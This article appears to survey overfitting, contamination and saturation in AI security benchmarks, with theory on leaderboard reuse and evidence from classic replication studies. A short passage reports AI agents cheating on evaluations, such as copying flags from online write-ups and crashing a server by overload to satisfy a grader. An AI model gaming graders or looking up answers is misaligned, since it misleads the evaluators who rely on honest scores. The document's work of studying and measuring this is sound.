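# Overfitting and decay of benchmarks in AI security research

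## What a security benchmark measures and how its score can mislead

A security benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems that find or exploit flaws in software. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, for instance to crash a program, read private data or run commands on someone else's machine. A patch is a code change that removes the flaw. Once a vulnerability becomes public, it usually receives an identifier called a CVE number, which anyone can use to look up what went wrong.

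Academic researchers use benchmark scores to show that a new method beats older ones. AI companies and governments use them to judge how much a model could help an attacker or a defender. Critics make two complaints about these scores and often treat them as one, though either can be true without the other. The first is that a benchmark is exhausted, meaning the best systems all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. The second is that its scores are hollow, meaning systems earned them through something other than the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

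### Four common designs

In most academic work on vulnerability detectors, the model must decide whether a single function, a named block of code that does one job, contains a vulnerability. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers from leading venues between 2020 and 2024 and found this format in 88% of them. They illustrate it with a function from TensorFlow Lite, a machine learning library. The function divides the size of an array by a number that the calling code supplies, and the program crashes if that number is zero (CVE-2021-29599). A detector is marked correct if it answers "vulnerable", but the function doesn't show whether the calling code can ever supply a zero, so even a careful human reader couldn't be sure from the function alone.

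Vulnerability detectors usually learn from examples. Researchers split a collection of functions, already labeled as vulnerable or not, into a training set and a test set, which they hold back to measure the model. A good test score is evidence that it works on unseen functions from the same collection, provided that nothing about the test set influenced how they built the model. Researchers can also test general-purpose language models on the same functions by prompting them, without this training. Some benchmarks set a stricter test with patched pairs, each consisting of a vulnerable function and the same function after its fix. The model gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one.

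Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges are puzzles from hacking competitions for people, and each is solved by obtaining a secret string called the flag. The AI entrant is an agent, a language model that works in steps with tools such as a command line. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 challenges from four competitions. One of them, MOTP, is a website whose login requires a one-time password. The agent gets the site's source files, which contain a dummy flag, and network access to a running copy that holds the real one. One file contains the username and password, both "admin". Another checks the one-time password so loosely that a value of the wrong data type passes. An agent that notices both mistakes can log in and read the flag.

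The agent works in a loop in which the model writes a command, the test environment runs it, and the output goes into the model's memory for the next step. The grader then awards 1 if the right string appeared and 0 if it didn't, regardless of how the agent found it. Zhang and colleagues rated each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, the agents of 2024 solved no task that had taken the fastest team longer than 11 minutes.

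A different design uses vulnerabilities that developers have already found and patched in real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 of these from 188 projects. The agent receives the code from before the patch and a short description of the flaw. One task describes an improper check in a module called "dnie" that leads to a heap buffer overflow, which means that the program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory. The agent must construct an input that triggers this error. To grade the attempt, the benchmark software runs the input on the unpatched and patched versions of the program, both with built-in checks that force a crash when memory errors occur. The input must crash the unpatched version but not the patched one. The second condition matters because a large program may have many ways to crash, and only a crash that the patch prevents points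 to the described flaw. This method of grading limits the benchmark mainly to memory errors in programs written in C and C++.

An attack takes more than reproducing a crash. In the 898 tasks of *ExploitGym* (2026), the agent starts with an input that triggers a vulnerability and must turn it into a working exploit. In CVE-Bench, the agent attacks a server running software with a known flaw. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which uses its own version of CVE-Bench, explains that the grader checks the server for a specific effect, such as a new file or a failure to respond.

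The fourth design is the cyber range, a simulated network of machines. According to *AgentCyberRange* (2026), CTF challenges and single-bug tasks typically leave out gaining a first foothold from outside a network, exploring from there, and taking over several machines in turn. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones around such a chain of steps. The agent's goal is to take sensitive data from a protected internal database (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the attack as 32 steps across about 20 machines and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The score is the number of steps the agent completes, so an agent that stalls halfway still gets partial credit.

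### Scoring a detector

An agent's headline score is usually the share of tasks or steps it completes. Detector scores need more care because a detector can either miss vulnerable code or flag safe code, and accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, doesn't distinguish between these errors. If one function in a hundred is vulnerable, a model that calls every function safe is 99% accurate, but *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) notes that such a model is useless.

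Researchers therefore count three things: true positives (TP), which are vulnerable functions that the detector flags; false positives (FP), which are safe functions that it flags; and false negatives (FN), which are vulnerable functions that it misses. *VulDeePecker* (2018), which introduced a detector based on deep learning, sets out the standard formulas:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of vulnerable functions that the detector finds.
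- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its alarms that are right.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low.

A further measure, the false-alarm rate, is the share of safe functions that the detector flags by mistake.

Scoring a tool by F1 means choosing to give precision and recall equal weight. *RealVuln* (2026) argues that this choice suits a tool developers run while writing code, where false alarms erode trust, but not the protection of live systems, where an attacker needs only one missed flaw.

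A detector can also raise its F1 by flagging more functions, whether or not it can tell vulnerable code from safe code. If half the functions in a test set are vulnerable, a detector that flags each one at random with probability *p* has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + 2*p*). If it flags everything, its F1 is 0.67. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven language models on 1,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1, which was also 0.67, but it flagged both versions in 82% of the pairs and got only 11% of the pairs right.

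### Six ways a score can mislead

Overfitting, in the broad sense, means doing well on particular data by relying on features that do not hold on fresh data. A system can do worse in practice than its benchmark score suggests for several reasons, and some of them are not overfitting, although that is what people usually suspect.

- A dataset artefact is a feature that predicts the right answer in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the skill. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined a set of code snippets in which 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 belonged to the safe class.
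- Adaptive overfitting happens when researchers let earlier test scores guide their design, for instance by setting the alarm threshold at whatever value works best on the test set.
- Contamination means that the model's training data included the tasks or their solutions. Zhang and colleagues took only challenges from 2022 to 2024 to reduce this risk.
- Answer lookup takes place during the test itself. CAISI found agents that searched the web for write-ups of Cybench challenges and copied out the flag.
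- Grader gaming satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task. On CVE-Bench, CAISI found agents that took a server offline by overloading it when they were supposed to exploit a particular flaw.
- An unrealistic task mix puts the system in conditions, or in front of proportions of easy and hard cases, that it would not meet in the field. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time on undefended networks and 0–55% once AI defenders were present.

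Answer lookup is easy to confuse with contamination, but only contamination requires that the solution existed when the model was trained. Using a benchmark newer than the model therefore does not prevent answer lookup.

Evaluators call both answer lookup and grader gaming cheating, without implying anything about the model's motive. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating by the gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it, and NIST's *Background* adds that the evaluator's intent counts, not the model's. This makes sense for measurement, since a copied flag is equally weak evidence of hacking skill whatever led the model to copy it. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair, because a model that keeps to the intended task can lose to one that does not. The remedy is to report both a pass rate, the share of tasks a system passed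 by any means, and a solve rate, the share it passed with no sign of cheating. The gap between them may be small. CAISI's lower bounds for successful cheating were 0.3% of Cybench logs and 4.8% on its version of CVE-Bench. However, AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

These problems should show up in different ways, but detecting them takes an experiment or record beyond the score. If a detector relies on a dataset artefact, its score should drop on data from another source. Adaptive overfitting should lower the score even on a fresh sample from the same source. A contaminated model should do better on tasks published before its training ended than on equally hard later ones. Cutting off the model's internet access stops most answer lookup, and reading the transcripts can expose grader gaming.

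### Why a full score settles little

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates the best systems. Saturation is one form of benchmark decay, in which a benchmark becomes less able over time to separate systems or predict how they perform elsewhere. An agent that solves 40 out of 40 CTF challenges may be very good at them, but it could get the same score if it had trained on the write-ups, found them online during the test, or done some of each on different challenges.

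Evidence from outside the benchmark can help. SecurityWeek reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. In a separate evaluation on more recently disclosed flaws, the same model found two zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. A model cannot look up or remember a flaw that nobody has published. So ExploitBench is exhausted for this model, but it would be hard to maintain that the skill behind the score is missing. (The two zero-days do not prove that the model earned every point on ExploitBench honestly.)

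Something similar happened with cyber ranges. After a model first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI responded with harder networks. The hardest has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never got through this network, but both newer models succeeded every time they finished a run. The harder test could again separate strong systems from weaker ones, as one would expect if the old range had simply become too easy.

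A score well below the maximum can also mislead. As the arithmetic above shows, a program that flags every function reaches an F1 of 0.67. If the best detectors on a benchmark also reach 0.67, they only match that program's F1, even though the benchmark appears to leave plenty of room for improvement.

### The same detector at two base rates

The task mix can distort a score even when the detector's training has no flaws. For example, if a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate runs on 10,000 functions, half of them vulnerable, it finds 4,500 of the 5,000 vulnerable functions and raises 250 false alarms on the 5,000 safe ones. Its precision is 4,500/4,750, or about 95%, and its F1 is about 0.92.

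If only 1% of 10,000 functions are vulnerable, the detector still finds 90 of every 100 vulnerable ones. But it also flags 5% of the 9,900 safe functions, which produces 495 false alarms. Precision falls to 90/585, about 15%, and F1 to about 0.26. The middle row of the table uses 26%, the share of vulnerable snippets in the dataset with the telltale buffer sizes.

| Share of functions vulnerable | Vulnerable functions found | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
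|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 0.92 |
| 26% | 2,340 | 370 | 86% | 0.88 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 0.26 |

The share of vulnerable functions is the base rate, and ignoring it when interpreting a score is the base-rate fallacy. The base rate matters even for excellent detectors. Arp and colleagues describe one with 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. With one attack per hundred harmless cases, it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 correct alarms. To get back to 95% precision at a base rate of 1%, the detector in the table would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.05%.

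The drop in precision is a problem for someone who has to check 585 alarms to find 90 flaws, and a benchmark that reports only the balanced result does not show it. But the drop is not due to overfitting, because the detector treats vulnerable and safe functions exactly as it did before and only their proportions have changed. A fall in F1 between a balanced test set and realistic code is therefore weak evidence of overfitting on its own. Recall and the false-alarm rate are more informative, because a change in proportions alone does not affect either. If recall had dropped from 90% to 40%, the base rate could not be the reason, but the detector might have learned quirks of its dataset or met harder vulnerabilities.

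## What theory predicts when many systems are tuned to one test

A benchmark score estimates a system's true score, the share of tasks it would get right given an unlimited supply from the same source. Because a benchmark holds only a sample of those tasks, some scores land above the true value and others below it by chance. Statisticians can calculate how large these errors are likely to be, but the calculation assumes that nobody used scores on that sample to design the systems, so it isn't valid for systems tuned to the test.

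### The margin for systems fixed in advance

Suppose researchers score one system on *n* pass-or-fail tasks that come independently from the source. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the score misses the true value by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). With *k* systems, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most *k* times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this combined bound:

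P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k·exp(−2ε²n)

If δ is the risk the researchers will accept, they can set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for ε:

ε = sqrt(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, all *k* scores then lie within ε of their true values. For 100 systems and δ = 0.05, 2k/δ is 4,000 and its natural logarithm is 8.29. On a test of 10,000 items, the margin ε is sqrt(8.29/20,000), or about 2 percentage points. On Cybench, which has 40 tasks, it is sqrt(8.29/80), or about 32 points. The middle column of the table uses the size of CyberGym.

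| Systems scored | Margin with 40 tasks | Margin with 1,507 tasks | Margin with 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 points | 3.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 32 points | 5.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 40 points | 6.5 points | 2.5 points |

The bound's margin of error grows slowly with the number of systems, which enters only through a logarithm. The number of tasks has a much larger effect, and halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. If one of 100 agents scores 50% on a 40-task benchmark, the bound allows a true score anywhere from 18% to 82%.

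Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound, so typical errors are smaller than this. Comparing two agents task by task is also more precise than comparing their separate margins of error, since a hard task tends to lower both scores. But tasks in real benchmarks are rarely independent. CyberGym has about eight vulnerabilities per project on average, and if those within a project resemble each other, the benchmark is only as precise as a smaller set of independent tasks would be.

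### When earlier scores guide later designs

The inequality applies only to a system that is independent of the test tasks. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains how competitions violate this condition. A team sees its score, keeps the changes that raised it and drops the rest, and each decision carries a little information about the test set into the next system. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) points out that this can happen even when nobody on the team sees a test item.

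One can correct the formula by counting every system the team might have submitted, including those it would have built if the scores had been different. A score on *n* tasks can take *n* + 1 values. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, calculate that a team that reacts to scores in a fixed way could therefore arrive at up to (n+1)^(k−1) different systems in *k* rounds. Replacing *k* with that number increases the margin for 100 rounds on 10,000 tasks from 2 points to about 21.

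This is a worst case, but Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack that produces errors of roughly that order. It applies to any leaderboard that scores lists of yes-or-no labels, such as "vulnerable" or "safe" for each function in a hidden test set.

1. Submit *k* lists of random labels.
2. Record the score of each list.
3. Throw away the lists that scored below 50%.
4. For each function, take the label that most of the remaining lists give it, and submit the result.

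On a test with 4,000 labels, a random list is right 50% of the time on average and typically deviates from that by 0.8 points. The lists that survive step 3 average about 50.6% because they happen to match these particular labels slightly better than chance. In the majority vote, these small advantages add up while the random errors mostly cancel. After 1,000 submissions, about 500 lists survive, and their vote should score about 61%. It would still score 50% on new functions, because the attacker has learned nothing about vulnerabilities. The bias grows like sqrt(k/n). Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which were used for the leaderboard. The leaderboard score became strongly biased as submissions accumulated, but the final list did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

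An honest researcher can do something similar by accident, because researchers ordinarily combine the ideas that scored well. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using 10,000 meaningless attributes and random labels. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both the training data and the holdout set (data held back for testing), then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the 10,000-item holdout set, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

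### Limiting what a score reveals

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives participants less feedback. The operator chooses a step size, say one percentage point. When a submission beats the best score so far by more than one step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it shows the old best again. Most of the random lists in the majority-vote attack would then get no score of their own, so the attacker couldn't tell which to keep.

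The guarantee holds because the leaderboard has few possible histories. With steps of one point, the best score can rise only about a hundred times, however many submissions arrive. The leaderboard's whole history can be described by listing which submissions set records and what they scored, so there are few possible systems to put into the formula. Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, while the bias from the attack on an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root.

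In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) work out a stricter version that reports only whether a submission set a record. With 50 submissions and at most seven records, the seventh record has about 14 million possible histories. On 5,000 test items, this raises the margin from 2.4 points at the first record to 4.7 at the seventh.

The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues answers more general questions. The analyst has free use of the training data but can access the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. When the analyst asks for a classifier's accuracy, Thresholdout compares the accuracy on the training set with the accuracy on the holdout set. If the two differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training value, and the analyst learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns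 the holdout value with noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The noise makes every answer nearly independent of any single holdout item, a property known as differential privacy, which keeps the analyst from fitting individual items. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits the training data grows more slowly than the square of that size. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their simulation with Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted to the holdout set.

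Both methods have limits. The simplest way to build a full leaderboard is to run one Ladder per team, which works only if no team uses several accounts. Blum and Hardt avoid that assumption by running one Ladder per rank. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee for participants with many accounts, but the amount of test data it requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Allouah and Duchi found a weakness that could also affect ordinary users. Many benchmarks report several criteria, so a submission can set a record under one weighting of them without setting one overall, and each such record reveals something about the test data.

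Allouah and Duchi attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks with random rules that decided which of two models answered each question, then combined the promising rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed only record overall scores, the final system ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 48.5% of trials. The rate was 95.2% when the leaderboard showed the task-by-task scores of every submission that no earlier one beat on every task. The attacks used thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this happens in normal development. Still, their method would suit agent benchmarks better than random labels would, because nobody can guess a flag, but a developer could randomly assign tasks to two agents that each solve some of them.

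Neither remedy helps much on a small benchmark, where the margin for even one untouched system is 21 points. Both also need an operator who keeps the answers secret, which is no longer possible for CTF challenges with published write-ups.

### Why the damage may stay small in practice

Most leaderboards use no such protection, yet replications of ImageNet, the best-known image recognition benchmark, showed little sign of adaptive overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder's rule themselves.

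Mania and colleagues offer another explanation: competing models are much alike. If two models are right and wrong on nearly the same items, a test set that overstates the accuracy of one will also overstate the accuracy of the other, so scoring the second adds little further risk of error. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that an average pair was both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If the models' mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. This similarity lets researchers test about four times as many models with the same one-point margin of error, provided the models are fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues also prove that similarity can help when earlier scores guide later models, though only under stronger conditions.

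It is uncertain whether this carries over to security. Mania and colleagues ask whether the similarity is specific to image classification. They also cite evidence that having many classes protects a benchmark from overfitting, but a vulnerability detector chooses between only two.

Bertran and colleagues tested a third idea, that successful designs are simple enough to describe in a few words and so have little room to fit quirks of the test set. They had AI agents develop models on eight datasets, none of them about security, and saw no overfitting when the agents received only scores. New agents given a summary of at most 32 tokens (word fragments) came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. The agents did overfit when they could read the validation data, the examples used for scoring, and were told to maximize the score by any means. In 38 of 102 checkpoints,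 the validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. Researchers who use a public vulnerability dataset can also read the test labels, though presumably they haven't been told to maximize the score by any means.

Even when tuning inflates every score, the ranking might stay the same if all the models are tuned equally. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on the test set as common practice and notes that no earlier study had isolated its effect when every model in a comparison is tuned this way.

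### Three parts of the gap between benchmark and field

All of these results concern new tasks from the same source as the test. People who use a detector or an agent care about real work, which may look quite different. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between an old and a new test set into three parts, and a similar split works for a benchmark and the field:

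benchmark score − field score = (benchmark score − true score on the source) + (true score on the source − field score)

The first bracket contains two of the three parts, sampling error and adaptive overfitting. For a system fixed in advance, it contains only sampling error. The second bracket is the third part, the difference between the test's source and real work.

For example, suppose a detector is right on 90% of a benchmark's 10,000 functions, 87% of a very large fresh sample from the same source, and 60% of a company's own code. Accuracy drops 3 points from the benchmark to the fresh sample. Sampling error alone would rarely exceed 1.4 points for one system fixed in advance, so adaptive overfitting is a likely cause of the rest. The further 27-point drop on the company's code comes from the difference in source.

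The theorems limit only the first bracket. Adding tasks from the same source, hiding the labels and using a Ladder all shrink that bracket but leave the second unchanged. A dataset artefact can therefore survive all three safeguards. For example, if nearly all buffers of size 32 in a collection are safe, nearly all will be safe in a fresh sample from it, and a detector that relies on buffer size will keep its score. A grader flaw that also affects new tasks can survive the safeguards too, as can a base rate that is far from the real one. Contamination belongs in the first bracket, but the theorems don't cover it because a model trained on the test tasks is not independent of them.

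The two brackets are hard to separate in practice because a new test set rarely comes from exactly the same source as the old one. Recht and colleagues note that testing a single model cannot show which bracket caused a drop in score, so they test many models from different years. If adaptive overfitting were the cause, later models should lose more than earlier ones, because the designers of later models had seen more scores on the old test.

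### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is a broader account of why measures fail. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Its examples come from fields such as teaching and wind power, but each variant has a counterpart in security benchmarks.

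In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. If 100 agents would each solve half of all possible CTF tasks, with independent successes, the best of them on a 40-task benchmark would typically solve about 28, or 70%, but only around 50% of new tasks. Every imperfect measure has this effect, but evaluators can correct for it by expecting the winner to do worse next time.

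Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes systems into a range where the old relationship between test score and target ability no longer holds. Among weak agents, CTF scores may track the ability to break into networks, since both require basic command-line skills. Among agents that solve nearly every challenge, the remaining differences in score may depend on obscure puzzle tricks that don't help in breaking into a network. *Embedded Agency* compares this to extrapolating beyond one's data, and describes it as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be abrupt.

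The causal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal. For example, a developer might notice that skilled agents solve many old CTF challenges, and then train a new agent on write-ups of those challenges. This raises the new agent's score on them without necessarily making it more skilled.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different aims. If a company buys whichever vulnerability scanner has the highest F1 on a public benchmark, a vendor can profit by adding rules that recognize the benchmark's functions. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect when the incentive itself creates the problem, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

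El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how large the gap can be in rare cases, and that long tails favor harm. If agents' scores never differ from their skill by more than a few points, the top scorer is probably still a good agent. But if one agent in a thousand finds a grader flaw that lets it pass every task, choosing the top scorer means choosing that agent, however little it can do on a real network.

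## How machine learning benchmarks were exhausted, and what replications found

Theory does not determine how large each part of the gap between benchmark performance and real-world performance is in practice. The best measurements come from outside security, where researchers have rebuilt famous test sets, written new problems to match old ones, and compared scores on public and hidden tests. Benchmarks in these fields stopped being useful for different reasons, only some of which cast doubt on whether the scores reflected real skill.

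### Language benchmarks from GLUE to HANS

GLUE, which dates from April 2018, combined nine tests of how well a model understands English. Humans scored an estimated 87.1 points, and the best models had passed that by mid-2019. By then GLUE's creators had published a harder successor, SuperGLUE, on which the best early system trailed humans by almost 20 points. Humans stayed ahead until January 2021, when Microsoft's DeBERTa model scored 90.3 against a human score of 89.8.

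Neither benchmark had room left to measure improvement, and there was also reason to doubt that the scores reflected only language skill. One of the GLUE tasks was natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the two main datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, paid workers had read the first sentence and written a second one to fit a given label. Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier that saw only the second sentence. It was right on 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, compared with about a third for guessing. The workers' wording had given the label away, as when they used words such as "nobody" in contradictions.

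The existence of a shortcut doesn't prove that models given both sentences rely on it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models use a related shortcut. Its dataset, HANS, contains sentence pairs in which the second sentence always reuses words from the first but often doesn't follow from it. For example, "The judge saw the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer saw the judge". Models trained on MultiNLI nearly always answered that the second sentence followed, so they were usually wrong when it didn't. These models included Google's BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI. Training on additional examples like those in HANS largely fixed the problem, so the models could learn the distinction, but MultiNLI had provided little training signal for it.

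### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 tests whether a model can sort small photographs into ten classes, and ImageNet uses larger photographs and a thousand classes. By 2018 researchers had been tuning models on both for almost a decade. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new CIFAR-10 test set and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points, with smaller drops for newer models. A year later Recht and colleagues extended the experiment to ImageNet and a wider range of models.

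Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection behind the original, and two of the researchers labeled them, as paid students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they collected Flickr photographs uploaded in about the same period. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 candidate images for a class and selected the ones that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it was called its selection frequency. The grids also included images from the original test set, so the researchers could choose new images with similar selection frequencies. The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

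Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than the sampling error of about one point. But the models' ranking hardly changed. The table shows six of the ImageNet models.

| ImageNet model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank | New accuracy if all images got harder by one fixed amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
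| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 | (used to set the amount) |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 | 72% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 | 66% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 | 61% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 | 42% |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 | 23% |

The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new test sets, whereas adaptive overfitting should have made them lose the most. Each extra point of accuracy on an old test set corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. They could not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, because the new images did not come from exactly the same source as the old ones.

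Small choices in selecting images can greatly affect measured accuracy. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labeled. Models scored 2 points higher than on the original images when the average selection frequency was 0.93, 3 points lower when it was 0.85, and 12 points lower when it was 0.73. This 14-point range is about as wide as the range among nearly all the neural networks newer than AlexNet. But selection frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the original images averaged only 0.71 and models scored much higher on them than on the new images at 0.73. It remains unclear why the new images were harder. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the old and new images.

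A simple model shows how a large drop can leave the ranking intact. Suppose each classifier has a skill *s*, and the difficulty of the images in a test set follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracy is:

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / sqrt(σ² + 1))

If the new images are harder on average but just as varied, the number inside Φ falls by the same amount for every classifier, so the ranking stays the same. The last column of the table shows the scores this predicts for the other models when the amount is estimated from PNASNet's drop. The predictions are within two points of the actual scores. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

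### Public and hidden scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, provides a cleaner test of adaptive overfitting. As *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains, a typical competition has a public leaderboard, where participants see their scores while they work, and a private one that stays hidden until the end. When the organizers divide one pool of data at random between the two, a difference between a system's two scores can only come from chance or from tuning to the public leaderboard.

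*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the public and private leaderboards of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had seen the same in a contest to predict photo quality, with 1,785 valid submissions. The 50 best entries scored nearly the same on the 3,600 public items as on the 8,400 private ones, and if anything did slightly better on the private ones.

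Individual entrants could still overfit badly. In a Kaggle contest with nearly 2,000 participants on detecting the Higgs boson, the team that led the public leaderboard fell to eighth on the final leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes this to overfitting, since the team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The winner's lead held up when researchers resampled the test data.

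Kaggle competitions may show less overfitting than ordinary benchmarks. A competition ends after some months, and participants know that their final ranking depends on hidden data, so they have a reason not to chase the public score. Researchers who publish results on a public vulnerability dataset usually face no final test on hidden data.

### Freshly written arithmetic problems

Language models also have the problem of contamination, where a model has seen the test problems in training. GSM8k, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, has been online since 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems that no model could have seen in training. People wrote them without help from language models and matched them to GSM8k in style and difficulty.

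Some models' scores fell substantially. Yi-6B-Chat, a small model, had the largest drop, from 43.7% to 35.7%, or almost a fifth of its score. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k problems from memory tended to have larger drops, but this explained only part of the differences between models.

Even among ten models with some of the largest drops, the ranking on GSM1k's new problems was almost the same as on GSM8k. These models scored between 32% and 83% on GSM8k and each lost 5 to 8 points on GSM1k, and only one pair changed places. Yi-6B-Chat was 1.8 points ahead of Phind-CodeLlama on GSM8k but 1.3 points behind on GSM1k. The ranking was stable partly because the models lost similar amounts. A model that scored 40% on both sets would have ranked below Yi-6B-Chat on GSM8k and above it on GSM1k.

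### When inflated scores still give the right ranking

These experiments support the best defense of benchmarks, which is that people mostly use them to compare systems, and a comparison can be right even when every score is too high. One system's lead over another has two parts:

lead of A over B on the benchmark = (true score of A − true score of B) + (inflation of A − inflation of B)

If two models' scores are both ten points too high, their ranking stays the same. A worse model ranks above a better one only if its extra inflation is larger than the better model's true advantage. The ImageNet models lost similar amounts of accuracy, and the true differences between them were often large, so researchers who picked the model with the highest score would have had one of the best.

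The defense fails when inflation varies between systems by more than their true scores do. This can happen if one developer trained on the test problems and another filtered them out, or if one agent looks up answers and another doesn't. The defense is also weaker near the top of a leaderboard, where the true differences are small. *MS MARCO* (2021), which analyzes a benchmark for search engines, reports that the leading system would on average rank only third or fourth on a set of private queries, depending on the measure. There were only 45 private queries, compared with 5,793 public ones, so chance alone could explain much of that drop in rank.

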